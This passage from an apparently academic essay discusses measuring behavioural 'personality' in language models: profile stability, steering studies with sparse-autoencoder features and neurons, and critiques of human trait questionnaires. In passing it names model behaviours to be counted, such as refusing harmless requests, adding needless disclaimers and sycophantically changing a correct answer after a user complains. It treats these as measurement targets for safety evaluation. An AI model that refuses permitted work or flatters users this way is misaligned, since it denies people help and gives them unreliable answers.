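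*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used a program to identify models from their questionnaire profiles. The program succeeded both on a repeated run it had not seen and after a change between English and Chinese, though it was less accurate when the language changed. A model's profiles were more alike within a language than across languages, but some of the pattern remained, including which questions the model treated as unanswerable. Because translation replaces every word, consistency across languages is stronger evidence than consistency across exact repetitions. But a model's general tendency to give high or low scores could also help identify it, so successful identification doesn't show how much of the result comes from the shape of its profile.

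Much smaller changes can matter too. Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. They looked at six effects of how people's trust in the healthcare system changed their reactions to an advertisement about blood pressure. Fixed personas matched the direction of five effects. When the researchers added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme to the prompt, the personas matched none. Guessing would match three on average. A researcher who had tried only the first prompt might well have concluded that the personas captured how trust works.

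### Who chooses the classes

Testing new wordings can rule out an arbitrary pattern, but researchers still have to decide which wordings belong together. They can group prompts by topic, tone, length, language, the user's apparent expertise or any number of other features, so a determined researcher can probably find some grouping in which a model looks consistent.

The way a researcher groups wordings into classes also changes the stability coefficient. Suppose that .10 of the .25 for model-by-wording interaction comes from whether the user is polite. If the researcher divides each class into polite and rude versions, that .10 moves into the model-by-class interaction. Profile stability with one wording per class then rises from .15/.50 (.30) to .25/.50 (.50), although the models have not changed. If the researcher keeps dividing until every wording is its own class, stability reaches .80,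 the figure for identical prompts, but the profile then describes only the wordings tested and can't predict responses to new ones.

The camp researchers' interviews with children and staff suggest a partial answer. Researchers could ask regular users when an assistant becomes evasive or too agreeable, collect the conditions they mention, and fix a list of prompt classes before scoring any replies. They could then keep a division between classes only if it improved predictions for prompts they had set aside. This would make it harder to tailor the classes to the results, but the list could still miss the class in which a model does something terrible, especially if users had never encountered such prompts.

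Classes based on topic are convenient, but like the dining hall and the woodwork lesson in the early studies of children, they group together different kinds of situations. A single conversation about history may contain a polite question, a false claim and a threat.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can record the activity inside a language model, change it and see how this affects the model's behavior, which was never possible with the children at camp. Two studies from 2026 do this while taking situations into account, and both treat personality as more than a pattern in behavior.

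Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, with one reaction showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other.

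The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they reworded the reactions, it was active in 349 and 20. The feature for openness was less distinctive, with 234 and 102 before rewording and 208 and 113 afterward. Rewording helps check that a feature responds to more than particular words, but it doesn't show that the model's own behavior stays the same when a user rewords a request.

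Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice about a separate set of everyday situations. The table shows how often the model chose an option reflecting a high level of the trait.

| Trait | Feature reversed | No change | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
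| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

At least 94% of the replies remained coherent and usable. This check was important because another method of changing internal activity raised neuroticism to 92.9% but left only about 14% of replies usable. The results are good evidence that some features can shift behavior across many situations, although the shift for openness was very small.

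But the percentages are averages over situations, so they don't show whether a feature matters more in some situations than others. The experiment also used only one model, so it doesn't show that such features cause the ordinary differences between models. Even if activating a feature makes one model more anxious, another model may be anxious for a different reason.

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at differences between situations. They sorted questions into 30 topics, such as fashion or family, and prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to answer them with high or low levels of each trait. Within each topic, they picked out the neurons (individual units of the network) that were active at clearly different rates under the two prompts. The set of neurons varied considerably by topic. In a simplified map of the activity, the most distant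 topics for one trait were about as far apart as different traits were.

They also report that questions on the same topic produced similar internal activity, and compare this to the stable situation-behavior patterns that Mischel and Shoda described. The comparison is loose, mainly because a difference between topics within one model is a situation effect, and becomes part of a signature only if other models react to the same topics differently. They also displayed the clusters with a method that finds the directions that best separate the topics, which favors tidy clusters.

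Wei and colleagues then built a steering method that adjusts the neurons associated with topics similar to the user's question. On an existing test with Llama, another model rated how well the replies expressed the intended personality. The new method averaged 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that ignored topic. The improvement came entirely from openness, where the new method scored 9.63 and the earlier one 8.50. Across the other four traits, the new method averaged slightly lower. It did better on all five traits in a test that Wei and colleagues designed to cover their 30 topics, and it also had the higher overall average with Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b-it. These results are encouraging but not yet strong evidence for taking situations into account, and Wei and colleagues list the fixed set of 30 topics as a limitation.

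Both studies still need behavior as a standard. Zhang and colleagues chose features by the replies those features produced, and Wei and colleagues judged their steering in the same way. Without those replies, nobody would know that a feature was related to extraversion.

Internal evidence could still add to a behavior-only definition. Two models may refuse the same dangerous requests, one because it responds to the danger and the other because it responds to a few alarming words. Their signatures will be identical until someone makes a dangerous request in bland language. If researchers could identify the feature behind each refusal, they might predict the difference before observing it. Neither study attempted such a prediction.

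### The case against human trait constructs

Both studies describe models using five traits that psychologists developed for people. Sühr and colleagues object to this and compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may display a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument rests on how a questionnaire works. In the simplest model, the answer to question i is

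Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, αᵢ is the usual answer to the question, λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and εᵢ is noise. Test designers estimate these values from a particular human population. "I am the life of the party" may be closely tied to extraversion among adults and have no connection with anything similar in a language model. Two equal scores would then mean different things. Before comparing models with people, researchers have to show that the questions work in the same way for both, a property called measurement invariance.

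Humanlike questionnaire scores are weak evidence about a model's traits. On one standard questionnaire with a five-point scale, average human scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66. If half of the questions for a trait are reverse-worded, a model that gives the same answer to every question will score 3, close to an average person.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on 244 models from 49 families. They first had to adapt the questions because the human versions did not describe language models adequately. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits effectively formed a single trait, with correlations of at least .92, so the usual five-part description of human personality did not fit.

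The 3% is less decisive than it seems, because even if the other 97% were all noise and reactions to particular questions, averages over 60 questions would correlate about .65 with averages over 60 others. But response bias could also produce that reliability, and the collapse of four traits into one makes it doubtful that these scores measure the traits they are named after.

*LLMs Aren't Human*, an earlier position paper by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), made a broader case. It took six characteristics from definitions of human personality: inner causes, stability over time, consistency across situations, differences between individuals, influence on behavior, and usefulness as a summary of behavior. It concluded that language models' answers to human personality tests do not fully meet any of them.

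A behavior-only definition avoids some of these objections because it doesn't require inner causes or a questionnaire that predicts behavior. It doesn't need human trait words either. Researchers can count how often a model adds a disclaimer, refuses a harmless request or changes a correct answer when the user complains. Zierahn and colleagues similarly propose that researchers evaluate models' behavior in specific tasks and develop descriptions suited to models, such as how strictly they follow instructions. Sühr and colleagues also call for clear behavioral dimensions along which models differ.

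A behavior-only definition still requires stability, consistency and differences between individuals. If models don't differ in how often they add disclaimers, or if their ranking changes every time someone rewords the request, there is no trait to report. Labels can also bring back assumptions about human motives. Calling a changed answer "sycophancy" suggests a wish to please, but the recorded behavior would be the same if the model had treated the user's complaint as evidence.

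### Matching the definition to the decision

Whether averages or signatures suit a language model better depends on what someone needs to predict. In the invented example, an average over 50 classes correlates about .28 with the reply to a single prompt from a new class. An average over ten prompts from the right class correlates about .56 with the reply to another prompt from that class. The smaller test's correlation is twice as high because it includes the model's particular reaction to the class, but the test doesn't help if the tester has chosen the wrong class.

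| What someone needs to know | Suitable definition | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model will misbehave at a particular service | Average over prompts | Prompts drawn from that service's actual use |
| Which circumstances lead it to misbehave | If-then signature | Several unseen wordings in each class |
| Whether the order of models will hold when one fixed prompt runs again | Repeatability for that prompt | Repeated replies to the exact prompt |
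| How behavior changes as a conversation gets longer | Reaction norm | The same request at several lengths |
| Whether a persona will behave like a particular person | Similarity between their signatures | The person and the persona in the same situations |

In safety decisions, the signature usually deserves more weight than it has received, because serious failures may occur only in a small class of prompts and a low average failure rate can hide them. The average remains the right measure when choosing a model for a large and varied service, where the total number of failures matters and the operator has good records of what users ask. An operator can calculate both from the same prompts if each class contains enough differently worded prompts.

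Under the rule adopted here, any change to the weights or the system prompt creates a new individual, so a signature measured earlier may no longer apply. To check, the operator can give the old and new versions the same unseen wordings, subtract the typical response to each prompt across a wider group of models, and compare the two profiles class by class.
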